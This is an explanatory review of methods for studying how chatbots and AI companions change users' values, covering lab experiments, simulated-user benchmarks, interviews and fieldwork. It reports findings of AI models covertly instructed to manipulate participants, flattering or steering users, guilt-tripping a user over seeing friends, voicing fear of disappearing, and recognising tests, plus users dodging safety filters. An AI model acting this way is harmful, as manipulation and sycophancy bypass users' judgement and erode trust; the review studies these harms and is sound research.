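# Qualitative and ethnographic methods for studying how deployed AI shapes users' values

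## What it means for an AI system to change a user's values, and what laboratory tests leave out

Qualitative research on deployed AI is the study of how people's wants, beliefs and principles change as they use chatbots in ordinary life, often over months or years. Researchers interview users, ask them to keep diaries, and do ethnography, which means spending long periods observing people in their own settings, online or off. They also read conversations from company logs or from chat histories that users share. Much of the interest is in AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not they were sold for that purpose.

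Qualitative and ethnographic studies of deployed AI have developed alongside laboratory tests, in which paid participants or simulated users interact with a model and researchers measure what happens in a single session. In either setting, researchers must define what counts as a change in someone's values.

### Values, preferences and beliefs

Suppose a woman, Ana, has eaten lunch with her mother every Sunday for ten years. In January she starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings, often about her family. By July she has stopped going to the lunches.

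Perhaps a belief changed, and Ana now thinks that her mother finds the lunches tiring. She cares about her family as much as before, and one phone call from her mother could bring her back the following week. Or perhaps a preference changed, because she now works late on Saturdays and would rather sleep. Or perhaps the change goes deeper, and Ana now ranks her own independence above loyalty to her family. In that case, she will probably also turn her brother down when he asks for help moving house, and think a little less of a colleague who has gone home to look after a parent.

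Values are the lasting principles a person uses to judge what matters across many situations. A preference is a want or choice about something in particular, and it may last only a week. A belief is a view of how things are. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or chooses, whether or not their values have changed. Ana's case is therefore a preference shift under every explanation, but a value change under only one of them.

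Psychologists make a similar distinction. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes values as broad motivational goals and guiding principles, and notes that psychologists distinguish them from attitudes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz theorizes that people also rank their values. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, or roughly, independence and tradition. Ana almost certainly cared about both in January, so if her values changed, the most likely change is in how she ranks them.

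A value can also change while behavior stays the same. Ana might keep visiting every Sunday out of habit, long after her family stopped mattering much to her, and a count of her visits would miss the change. Or she might have only picked up new vocabulary. After six months of reading about "boundaries", she may describe a wish to sleep in as a matter of principle, and an interviewer who takes the word at face value will record a value change that never happened. A real change in values differs from these cases mostly in breadth and persistence. It shows up in situations that have nothing to do with lunch, and it remains after someone corrects Ana's mistake about her mother.

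### Manipulation, persuasion and changes a person would endorse

Whether a chatbot changed a user's values is a separate question from whether it did anything wrong. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than by informing it. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, places it alongside coercion and rational persuasion as one of several ways to influence what people do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons to change her plans, so he might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her feel guilty about hers.

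A chatbot can do the same. It gives Ana a fact to think about if it points out that she has described coming home upset on four of the last five Sundays. But if it tells her that nobody at that table understands her the way it does, it is using her loneliness to influence her.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's thinking, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person thinks it over. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to chatbots. A model may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and flattery can exploit someone's judgement whether or not the model has intentions. For studying users, it seems better to leave intention out and look at how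 the influence works on the person.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their account, a manipulative reply wrongs Ana even if she ignores it or it happens to leave her better off.

People often change their values for good reasons, and a conversation with a chatbot might prompt such a change. The natural test is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about, but the answer depends on when one asks. In January, Ana put family first and would have been dismayed by the values she holds in July, when she sees nothing wrong with them. Relying on the earlier judgment could rule out ever outgrowing a value, while relying on the later one means that any sufficiently effective influence passes the test, because the person it changed now approves.

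*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents a person's preferences as a mathematical reward function that can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. Existing alignment methods assume that this function stays fixed, and the paper shows that they may therefore implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways those people do not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either errs towards undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

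So an observer cannot settle the matter from Ana's behaviour alone. Her absence on Sunday could reflect a mistaken belief, a wish for sleep or a new ranking of values, and it could follow from good advice or from flattery. A transcript helps more, because a reader can judge whether the conversation had the potential to distort her beliefs, value judgements or actions, but it does not show which sentence moved her. She may have ignored the flattery and acted on the one plain fact in the exchange. Ana can give reasons that her behaviour cannot show, but her account is imperfect evidence because people do not always notice when something has bypassed their judgement. Researchers still have to rely on such accounts, and much of their method consists of ways to check them.

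### Experiments with human participants

Laboratory researchers avoid some of these problems by picking the topic, deciding what the AI system will argue for, and assigning people to conditions at random. They can then attribute a difference between groups to the conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms. Each participant first marked their position on an issue, such as a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over a set of information cards slanted towards one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side under hidden instructions. For half of them, the instructions required specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, the instructions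 set the same kind of covert goal without requiring those tactics, and prohibited deception and invented misinformation.

Participants then marked their position again and faced two small tests of commitment. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic organisation that the researchers had invented. In finance, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements.

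Conversation often had a stronger effect than the cards, but not always. On policy, people who had chatted with the model were more likely than card readers to strengthen their view and to sign. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants who used the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who had only read cards. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

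In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed minds about equally well on policy, and in the other domains the manipulative one did better on only some measures. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in belief, and disparaging outsiders with more. These correlations may not be causal, since guilt may turn up most in conversations with people who were already resisting. Even so, they suggest that counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is a poor way to infer how the conversation affected the reader.

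The outcome measure also has limits. Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy, which is apt because the score is the same whether a participant may have been moved by sound arguments or by tricks. The measure is also fairly crude. A "flip" means crossing the midpoint, so moving from 49 to 51 counts but moving from 5 to 45 does not. Finally, it tracks a person's opinion about a single policy, portfolio or supplement, rather than a value.

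### Tests with simulated users

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so many evaluators replace the participant with a language model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent example, with 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. For each criterion, a model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then plays the user in conversations of at most six turns with each of ten target models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The simulated user has a persona, an ordinary reason for seeking help, and a hidden goal of making the target model fail. A judge model reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour in question occurred.

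The target models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it. They avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that, but in only 44.6% when the harm was psychological. On criteria about a user's agency and purpose, they showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%.

The transcripts are more informative than the averages. One simulated user, weighing a stable job against an offer in another city, grew impatient with balanced advice until GPT-5.6 Terra flatly told it to turn the offer down. Another complained about a sister's unwanted suggestions and pressed for a comparison, and Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." Gemini's reply is uncomfortably close to the one imagined for Ana.

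The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is respectable. But the scenarios are stress tests, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The simulations also involve no person whose beliefs could change, and the researchers state that simulations of this kind cannot represent dependency or belief change.

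*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to values, at least in name, because one of the six behaviours covered by its 3,000 tests is "Avoid Value Manipulation". In a single message, a simulated user professes a highly unconventional value, such as one to do with palindromes, and describes a decision in which it competes with a conventional benefit such as money. An evaluator model scores whether the assistant goes along with the odd value or steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values partly to keep safety filters from affecting the results, since in early testing assistants had refused queries that seemed harmful. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst on this test.

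That result is hard to interpret. A friend who asks whether someone is sure about giving up the money is hardly manipulating them, because steering becomes manipulation only when it bypasses the person's judgement. The test measures how readily a model pushes, but not whether the push is manipulative or whether anyone would yield to it.

It is also unclear how well simulated users stand in for real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) calls evaluation by real users the gold standard, but costly, and notes that no earlier benchmark existed for checking simulators against human evaluation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution because researchers have already found flaws in simulated participants in social science. The DeepMind study provides a small piece of direct evidence. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues on the policy topics, the model used manipulative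 cues more often than it had with real people. They think this is probably because real and synthetic participants behave differently.

Many benchmarks of "values" measure the values a model expresses, not the user's. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit and found that models consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. If Ana's chatbot has the same slant, its advice probably leans towards skipping lunch. The finding suggests what kind of change researchers could look for in users, but it isn't evidence that Ana's values, or anyone else's, have changed.

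### What the laboratory leaves out

Ecological validity is how far a finding holds when people use a system in ordinary conditions. Five exchanges on a test platform may be close enough to ordinary use for a chatbot that helps someone pick a savings product, but they are not close enough for an AI companion.

The most obvious gap in laboratory tests is time. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night since January may have exchanged thousands of messages with it, and a remark in July can affect them because of something they confided in March. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that some behaviours become worrying only through repetition, and they plan longer conversations. Some randomised trials now run for weeks, which narrows the gap. ImpactBench also leaves out the stored memories, system prompts and safeguards of a finished product, because it tests models through their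 programming interfaces. Any of these could change the interaction substantially.

Laboratory tests also leave out the user's relationship with the system. Participants in the DeepMind finance and health experiments believed they were trying out a new platform. They had not picked the system, given it a name or come back to it after a bad day. People who choose an AI companion often give it some standing to advise them, much as they would a friend, and the same sentence can affect them differently when it comes from the companion. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts they did not study.

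The stakes were also small, since participants could lose at most a modest bonus. No review board would let researchers try to talk people out of their marriages or their religion, so experiments cannot set out to produce the changes that worry people most.

Finally, trials that recruit crowd workers for short paid tasks miss people who would never sign up, such as a teenager who hides an AI companion from their parents or a man who is ashamed of how much he talks to his.

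Experiments still have a large advantage over interviews, because they can establish that a conversation caused a change. An interview with Ana cannot do that on its own, since she might have stopped going to the lunches anyway.

### How unsettled the measures are

Studies outside the laboratory still face the measurement problem. Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, reviewed 71 works from 2017 to 2025 on close relationships between people and machines, including robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Only 31 explicitly defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship or attachment, and four defined the relationship as companionship by name.

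The problem is worse in quantitative research. Banks and Li found 24 works that used quantitative self-reports, which together measured more than 50 distinct variables. Intimacy, the most common, appeared in only seven works. Attachment appeared in five, and its meaning differed almost every time. One questionnaire, adapted from research on attachment to brands, covered how irreplaceable the machine felt, while another covered psychological distance and feelings of disconnection. Two studies can therefore both report that users grew attached to a chatbot even though they measured different things. Researchers had taken 28 measures from the study of human relationships, often without validating them for machines.

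Little of this literature addresses value change. Banks and Li cite eight works that treat companionship as affecting a person's desires, preferences or personal growth, often gradually. Only three are empirical. The others are theoretical papers, a psychoanalytic essay and a piece of film criticism.

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, has since developed a dedicated questionnaire with 467 people who use AI companions and checked it with a second sample of 249. Better instruments like this will make studies easier to compare, but they measure how people experience the relationship and don't show how it affects their values. Researchers who don't yet know what to measure have good reason to start with open questions and let users describe the change in their own words.

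### Reactivity, recall bias and selection bias

Those descriptions can mislead in several ways. One is reactivity, a change in behaviour that the study itself causes. If Ana knows a researcher will read her chats on Friday, she may stop asking about her mother, or start arguing with the chatbot to show she can. Experimenters can hide their purpose behind a cover story, as the DeepMind team did with its invented platforms, but a fieldworker who visits someone for months with that person's informed consent mostly cannot. A similar problem arises with AI models, which increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out that this affected their results.

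Recall bias is error that arises because people remember and retell the past selectively. If an interviewer asks Ana in July how she felt about the lunches in January, she may well say that she had always dreaded them, because that would explain her present situation. This bias is unusually hard to deal with in studies of value change because Ana judges her old life by her present values, so the change being studied also distorts her memory. Messages she wrote in January are better evidence of what she thought then, if she kept them and is willing to share them.

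Selection bias is error that arises when people who take part in a study differ from those who do not. The empirical studies in Banks and Li's review relied on convenience samples, drawn for example from online panels and existing user communities. A call for volunteers on a fan forum for a companion app will probably miss people who deleted the app, whether they left after a bad month or because they had got what they needed. Recruiting more people from the same forum does not help, because it still leaves out these former users.

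## In-depth interviews with users

An in-depth interview is a long conversation in which a researcher asks someone about their experience and follows up on the answers. Faulty memories and the absence of people who didn't volunteer can distort the results, and the extent of the distortion depends largely on how researchers run the study.

### Recruitment and screening

Researchers can't easily draw a random sample of people who are in love with a chatbot, so they usually recruit where such people gather online. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited on rednote, a Chinese social platform where AI romance had become a popular topic. They posted invitations in three waves, contacted more than 200 people who posted about the subject, and ended up with 30 participants. Two other people backed out when they learned the researchers would record the interviews.

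Researchers screen volunteers to check that they have had the experience being studied. Pang and colleagues compared each volunteer's questionnaire with their rednote profile and required at least ten public posts or comments about an AI partner. The requirement excludes impostors, but also people who have an AI partner and never post about it.

Payment makes screening more important. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) advertised a paid survey in AI companion communities and got 502 responses. Many were spam, including some that gave the companion's name as "ChatGPT". The researchers paid 80 people and kept 43 after a second check for implausible or low-quality answers.

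Forum moderators often control access to participants, and they can affect what researchers ask. Three moderators reviewed Lee and colleagues' survey. In the versions posted in two Reddit communities, the researchers left out some questions about how humanlike a companion seemed because of concerns that these might imply AI is conscious.

Recruiting is easier when the experience is common. For *Chatbots for News* (2026), CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, interviewed 53 people in India and the US who used chatbots at least weekly. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, the researchers found people through a commercial recruitment platform and aimed for as much variety as possible in age, income, education and politics. After about 18 interviews in each country, they looked for groups they had missed, such as people aged 55 and over.

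### Asking about change without suggesting it

Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher works from a guide of topics and main questions but can change the order and pursue whatever comes up. Pang and colleagues' guide had ten themes, from how the relationship began to its effects on offline life, with extra questions for people who also had a human partner.

The wording of a question can easily suggest the answer. Sceptical outsiders had previously interviewed some of Pang and colleagues' participants, asking questions like "Weren't you too lonely when you started chatting with AI?" That question presupposes loneliness and puts the person on the defensive. "How has your companion changed your values?" is more polite, but it still assumes that the person's values changed and that the companion caused the change.

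The interviewer would do better to ask Ana to describe an ordinary Sunday last January, then a recent one, and let her point out any difference. If she does, the interviewer can ask "What else was going on around then?" so that she can bring up her late shifts and her mother as well as the chatbot. To find out whether a value changed or only a preference, the interviewer can ask about situations unrelated to lunch, such as her brother's request for help. Direct questions about the chatbot can wait until near the end and should include whether she has ever ignored its advice.

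In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) used a similar order of questions with 25 users. They first asked about the relationship as a whole and its most memorable moments, then about times when the participant had felt unsure or uncomfortable. Anything a participant brings up in the open part is stronger evidence, because the interviewer has not yet hinted at it.

Interviewers' own experience with AI can also affect what participants tell them and how they interpret it. Pang and colleagues all use conversational AI, two had experimented with AI intimacy, and they told participants so. Several participants were relieved not to have to defend their relationships, and talked openly about romance and sex. But a sympathetic insider may miss signs of harm, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their background could incline them towards favourable interpretations.

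### Going through saved chats

Saved chatbot conversations can reduce recall bias in interviews. Unlike spoken conversations with a friend, they are often still on the user's phone, with dates. To explore whether a chatbot talked Ana out of the Sunday lunches, an interviewer can ask her to open a conversation from January and read parts of it aloud. She then doesn't have to rely on memory for what she wrote, or for whether she or the chatbot first complained about the lunches. If she says she always dreaded them but the chat shows her looking forward to one, she and the interviewer can discuss the discrepancy.

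CNTI's researchers watched people use chatbots during hour-long interviews because people's reports of their own information habits are unreliable. The first 10 to 15 minutes covered general habits. Participants then shared their screens and talked through a chatbot query as they made it, and in the last third they went back over past queries. CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* shows that this approach revealed behaviour that questions alone would have missed. Interviewees in both countries said they worried about privacy, yet some had freely given chatbots their full name, birth date or detailed medical documents.

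Pang and colleagues used a lighter version. A few days before each interview, they asked the participant for a screenshot, post or anecdote about a memorable moment with their AI partner, then used it to prepare follow-up questions. This helps people remember details, but memorable moments are a poor sample of a relationship. To trace gradual change, researchers would do better to choose which dates the material comes from, such as the first week and then one day in each month.

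Some bias remains even with saved chats. Ana may steer the researcher away from some of them, and what she typed in January may differ from what she thought. Some researchers pair interviews with diaries to get a more accurate record of what people thought at the time.

### From recordings to themes

Software now usually produces the first transcript. Zhang and Xie checked their transcripts against the recordings by hand, kept participants' switches between Chinese and English, and analyzed the interviews in the original language. Checking by hand is tedious, but it can catch errors such as a dropped "not", which can reverse what someone said about their values.

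The usual next step is thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages with codes and group the codes into themes. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in *Digital Companionship*. They read the transcripts several times and took notes, coded the passages that seemed meaningful, and sorted the codes into candidate themes. They then checked these themes against the coded passages and the full transcripts, and merged, split or dropped some before defining the rest.

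In Ana's transcript, a researcher might code "I used to feel I owed them every Sunday" as *past duty to family* and "now I ask what I want" as *own wishes first*. Together, these codes could support a theme about moving from obligation to choice. Another researcher might code the second remark as *self-help vocabulary* and see no change in values.

Researchers deal with such disagreements in several ways. In the Manoli study, a second researcher coded a tenth of the transcripts for comparison. Lee and colleagues had pairs of researchers code each of the first ten interviews and discuss their differences. They did not calculate an agreement score, because they wanted to bring out several interpretations rather than settle on one. Pang and colleagues had three people independently code the fifteen longest transcripts, and later tested their emerging themes against excerpts that contradicted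 them.

That last step seems especially valuable for studying value change. If interviewers ask 30 people about their lives with an AI, they will almost certainly find a theme of transformation. The useful check is to look for people who talked to a chatbot just as much and changed little. Agreement between coders is a weaker safeguard because it shows only that they read a transcript the same way, not whether the participant's account is right.

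### What users report

Lee and colleagues used triangulation, which means checking different kinds of evidence about the same people or question against each other. Between October and December 2025, they combined 13 interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, the 43 survey responses, and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The interviewees had been in their relationships for 4 to 28 months.

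None of the 13 users had set out to find a romantic partner. They had come to the chatbot out of curiosity, or for things like job applications, writing and role play. So all of them had undergone a preference shift, whether or not their values changed. Some felt that a companion was more authentic when it disagreed with them or "called out" their behaviour. If that is common, a chatbot could gain a lot of influence without flattering its users.

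The three sources fit together best on the effects of model updates. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many interviewees felt that their companion had changed or gone silent. Dated Reddit posts show that sentiment had been slowly improving before the release and slowly worsened after it. To get their companions back, several participants moved them to other companies' models, and one used the word "glow" in place of "love" to avoid setting off safety filters. The Reddit data are good evidence that the update upset the community, but they cannot confirm what any one interviewee says about their own beliefs.

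Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of ChatGPT and half of Replika, an app sold for companionship, and interviewed 15 from each group. The two products' uses overlapped considerably. About half of the Replika interviewees also used it for practical tasks, and about a third of the ChatGPT interviewees used it for emotional support. One divorced 43-year-old man stopped looking for human dates as soon as he "met" his Replika. His preferences clearly shifted, but he had also come to believe that romance was no longer realistic after his divorce and while raising a child, so he might have stopped anyway.

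The survey by Manoli and colleagues came closest to measuring values when it asked about moral standing. People who thought their own chatbot deserved rights also tended to support rights for AI in general, with a correlation of 0.78 among ChatGPT users and 0.72 among Replika users. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this may be a "spillover" from one chatbot to AI as a whole. But they measured both attitudes at the same time, and someone who believed in AI rights before using the chatbot would give the same answers. Controlling for general attitudes to AI, as they did, helps but does not show which view came first.

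Pang and colleagues recorded over 62 hours of interviews, about two hours per person. They argue that an AI partner amplifies the emotional state the user brings to it, so that some people heal and grow while others become dependent or withdraw. One woman's lively companion encouraged her to meet people and try things she had been afraid of. Another participant had lost hope in human relationships, but blamed an ex's infidelity rather than the AI. Amplification is plausible but hard to test with interviews alone, because someone who was already withdrawing from friends might have continued at the same pace without a chatbot, and in an interview that would look much like amplification.

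The same study contains a plausible example of manipulation. When one man mentions going out with close female friends, his AI companion goes quiet, then says it hopes he won't forget about it while he is having fun. He told the interviewers that this makes him feel guilty, as if he were betraying it. A chat transcript would have included the remark but not his guilt. The guilt alone doesn't show whether he now sees his friends less.

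Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people from Reddit forums about what they get out of AI companionship. One said the AI "has this effect of sharpening my world views", because it helps him put his feelings about identity and ethics into words. That could mean he now understands values he has long held, that he holds them more firmly, or that he settled on them during the conversations. Asking him for an opinion he would have put differently a year ago might help distinguish these possibilities.

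Another of Eom and Renner's participants had become more confident and more eager for company. When asked why, this person mentioned both the AI's constant affirmation and the work of sorting out psychological problems, but couldn't say which was responsible. Probably more participants are unsure of the cause than admit it. The researchers warn that retrospective accounts cannot establish how AI companionship affects people over time.

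### The participant who left a religion

P3, one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, left a religion and credited an AI companion for it. Of the changes in these studies, this is probably the closest to a change in values. But P3 might have stopped believing the doctrine, or wanting to attend, without caring any less about tradition or community.

P3's account deserves some weight. People rarely misremember whether they left a religion, and P3 knows things about the process that no chat log would contain, such as which conversation stayed with them for days. The mechanism is also plausible. Lee and colleagues argue that long interaction with an AI system that makes suggestions and remembers earlier exchanges can be enough to influence people significantly, even if the system is not superintelligent.

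But P3's account is evidence about the cause only to the extent that P3 would have been less likely to give it if the companion had made no difference. There are several reasons to think that P3 might have given it anyway:

- People leave religions without any help from chatbots, and someone who is already on the way out may talk it over with whoever is available.
- P3 had shaped the companion's personality with custom instructions, so it may have echoed doubts that P3 brought to it.
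- Something else may have happened in the same months. About half of the interviewees described past trauma, for example, and many had joined online communities where they met new people and ideas.
- P3 had told their husband that they loved the companion, and people tend to give those they love a large part in their life story.

Lee and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion than in their results. In the results, they write that participants "attributed" changes in belief to a companion, and they give P3 as the example. In the discussion, they list P3's departure from religion among the "tangible effects" of what companions write. The evidence supports only the more cautious wording in the results.

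Even if the companion did cause the change, it may not have manipulated P3. It could have answered honest questions about doctrine with honest arguments, or it could have exploited P3's attachment. The companion did say it was afraid of disappearing, which many people would find hard to ignore, but the paper doesn't link those fears to religion.

Dated chats would help most. If they showed that P3 was already planning to leave in the first week, the companion's role would be limited to keeping P3 company while that happened. If they showed that P3 was a settled believer whom the companion pressed repeatedly, P3's claim would be much stronger, and a reader could judge whether the pressure was manipulative. Some of this record may well exist, since P3's companion wrote documents to preserve the memory of the relationship. P3's husband could give a second account, and old messages to friends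 might show when the doubts began. A later interview could establish whether the change lasted, especially if an update had altered the companion in the meantime.

It would also help to find people who had similar doubts, talked to a companion about them for just as long, and kept their faith. Their accounts could not show what happened to P3, but without them it is hard to know whether such conversations usually change people's faith.

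### What a small sample can catch

One case in 13 interviews, or about 8%, is weak evidence of the rate among users in general. Even if Lee and colleagues had picked their interviewees at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 36%.

Small samples are better for discovering that an experience exists. Suppose that 5% of users have it. The chance that a randomly chosen user has not had it is 0.95, so the chance that none of *n* users has had it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one case is therefore:

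1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of users have had a particular experience, 16 interviews with randomly chosen users have a 56% chance of including someone who has had it. That chance rises to 79% with 30 interviews and 95% with 59. If only 1% of users have had the experience, the chance with 30 interviews is about 26%. So if researchers interview 30 people and nobody describes a change in values, such changes could still be fairly common among users.

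This calculation assumes that the 5% rate among all users also holds among the people interviewed, but researchers who recruit from forums interview only people who saw the invitation and answered it. If people whose values had changed were four times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up about 17% of volunteers, and 16 interviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they were only a quarter as likely, perhaps because they were ashamed or had left the forum, they would make up 1.3% of volunteers, and the chance would fall to 19%. Researchers generally can't tell which situation they are in, because they know almost nothing about the people who did not reply.

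The formula also assumes that participants are independent of one another. Pang and colleagues let participants refer others, and two of the 30 were friends. Twenty-one also mentioned the same influencer, whose posts about her relationship with a ChatGPT persona had drawn millions of views. People who learned about AI romance from the same posts may also have picked up the same way of describing it, so these 30 interviews contain less information than 30 unrelated ones.

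Eom and Renner kept interviewing until they found no new categories, a point called saturation. Saturation is a sensible way to judge whether the main themes are covered, but a poor guide to rare experiences. If 5% of users share an experience, a random sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of missing it. Manoli and colleagues did not aim for saturation, and chose 15 people per group to balance depth against variety. CNTI's researchers avoided quantifying how often behaviours occur, which seems wise for samples of this kind.

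### Interviews conducted by Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has got around the limit on how many people researchers can interview by having Claude do the interviewing. In a first test, published in December 2025, Claude talked to 1,250 professionals, recruited through crowdworking platforms, for 10 to 15 minutes each about AI in their work (Anthropic, 2025). Claude drafted an interview plan, which human researchers edited. It then conducted the interviews by text, adapting its questions to the answers, and helped the researchers analyse the transcripts.

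Anthropic then opened a similar interview to users of its Claude.ai app for one week. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked each person a fixed list of questions, followed up on the answers, and later sorted the conversations into categories.

Rare experiences are much less likely to go unnoticed in a sample this large. If one user in a thousand has had some experience, a random sample of 30 has about a 3% chance of including such a person, while a sample of 80,508 should include about 80. Some remarks bear directly on value change. A student in Japan felt that Claude was the one drawing the line between the two of them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion." An American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in their family, one of the things that could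 have happened to Ana.

About 22% of respondents raised concerns about human autonomy, and 11% about sycophancy. These figures include fears about the future, because Claude had asked how AI might develop in ways that went against what respondents valued. They don't measure how many people had been flattered or had lost some autonomy.

Still, a short interview can get past a surface preference to something close to a value. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some turned out to want more time with their families.

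Changes are harder to trace in a 15-minute text interview conducted by Claude. Pang and colleagues had about two hours with each person, enough to discuss the start of a relationship, its effects on the rest of the person's life, and old screenshots. Claude has little time for any of that, and it cannot hear someone hesitate. The main questions in the large study were also about what people want from AI, rather than how their wants had changed.

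Some qualitative researchers raise a more basic objection in Social Science Space (2026). They question whether a model with no lived experience or capacity for self-reflection can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds. This didn't seem to bother participants in Anthropic's first test, nearly 98% of whom rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. Those ratings show that the interviews were pleasant but not that they were deep, though people in the larger study did confide in Claude about bereavement, war and the breakdown of friendships.

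The more serious difficulty is that an AI company used its own product to ask people about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that people may answer an AI interviewer differently. Some may soften their criticism of Claude when Claude is asking, while others may admit things to it that they would hide from a person. At least one respondent, from South Korea, was blunt about having confided in Claude instead of a friend, calling it "a stupid choice" and saying it had cost them the friendship.

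Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answers, and describes the tool partly as a way to learn what its users want and need. In the large study, Claude asked about hopes before concerns, and the respondents were active users who had found Claude worth continuing to use. Two-thirds of them viewed AI positively. In a separate Anthropic survey of the American public, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The results don't conflict, because the questions were different, but people with so little trust in AI companies seem unlikely to accept an invitation from one to talk about their lives.

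Anthropic released the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews, with the participants' consent, so other researchers can recode them and check some of this work. Anthropic also compared the interviews with its usage data. Of the professionals, 65% said AI mainly helped them do tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47% of the tasks in a separate sample of Claude conversations fit that description. The two samples contained different people, which may explain part of the gap, but the participants may also have been describing how they would like to work.

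For newer interviews, Anthropic may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare what the same person says in different studies. It has also announced interviews about Claude's effects on wellbeing over time. Interviewing a few hundred people twice, six months apart, would probably be more useful for studying value change than interviewing another 80,000 once, because researchers would not have to rely on people's memories of what they used to want.

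## Fieldwork in daily life and in online communities

Repeated interviews reduce memory errors, but researchers still learn only what participants choose to tell them. Ethnographers spend weeks or months around the people they study, watch how a technology fits into a home or a working day, and compare what people say with what they do.

Suppose a fieldworker had visited Ana every other Sunday since January. The fieldworker could have seen whether Ana opened the chatbot before or after ringing her mother to cancel, and whether Ana had just come off a late shift. She might also have noticed things Ana would never think to mention, such as how Ana turns her phone face down when her brother walks in. If Ana said in July that family no longer mattered much to her, but spent an hour choosing her mother's birthday present, the fieldworker would have good reason to doubt that Ana's values had changed.

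### Field notes, forums and the researcher's own life

Fieldworkers write notes during a visit or within a few hours of it. Good notes separate what happened from what people said about it and how the researcher interpreted it. "Ana read the reply twice, then cancelled" is an observation, but "the reply persuaded her" is a guess that later evidence may contradict. Notes are especially useful for studying values because the fieldworker writes them before anyone knows the outcome.

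In participant observation, the researcher joins in the activity as well as watching it. Rheams (2024) planned a study around this method at the software company Atlassian to learn where an AI assistant would fit into customer support engineers' daily work. But people then saw AI as a threat to support jobs, and Rheams was a colleague who advised senior leadership. An engineer could easily have suspected that the notes would help decide who kept a job. Staying longer reduces such reactivity, since few people can keep up an act for weeks, but the engineer would still have a reason to be careful.

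Observing a forum is cheaper and less intrusive than fieldwork in daily life. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026), researchers spent three weeks in March 2025 following Chinese users who ask generative AI to tell their fortunes. They read posts and comments on platforms including rednote and WeChat, and saved 1,842 by hand. They looked for people describing their own use, for example by sharing a reading or judging its accuracy. Community norms shape forum posts, but researchers' expectations do not. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, describes a similar trade-off. Observers also miss whatever people leave out, such as readings that someone may have discarded before sharing one that seemed accurate.

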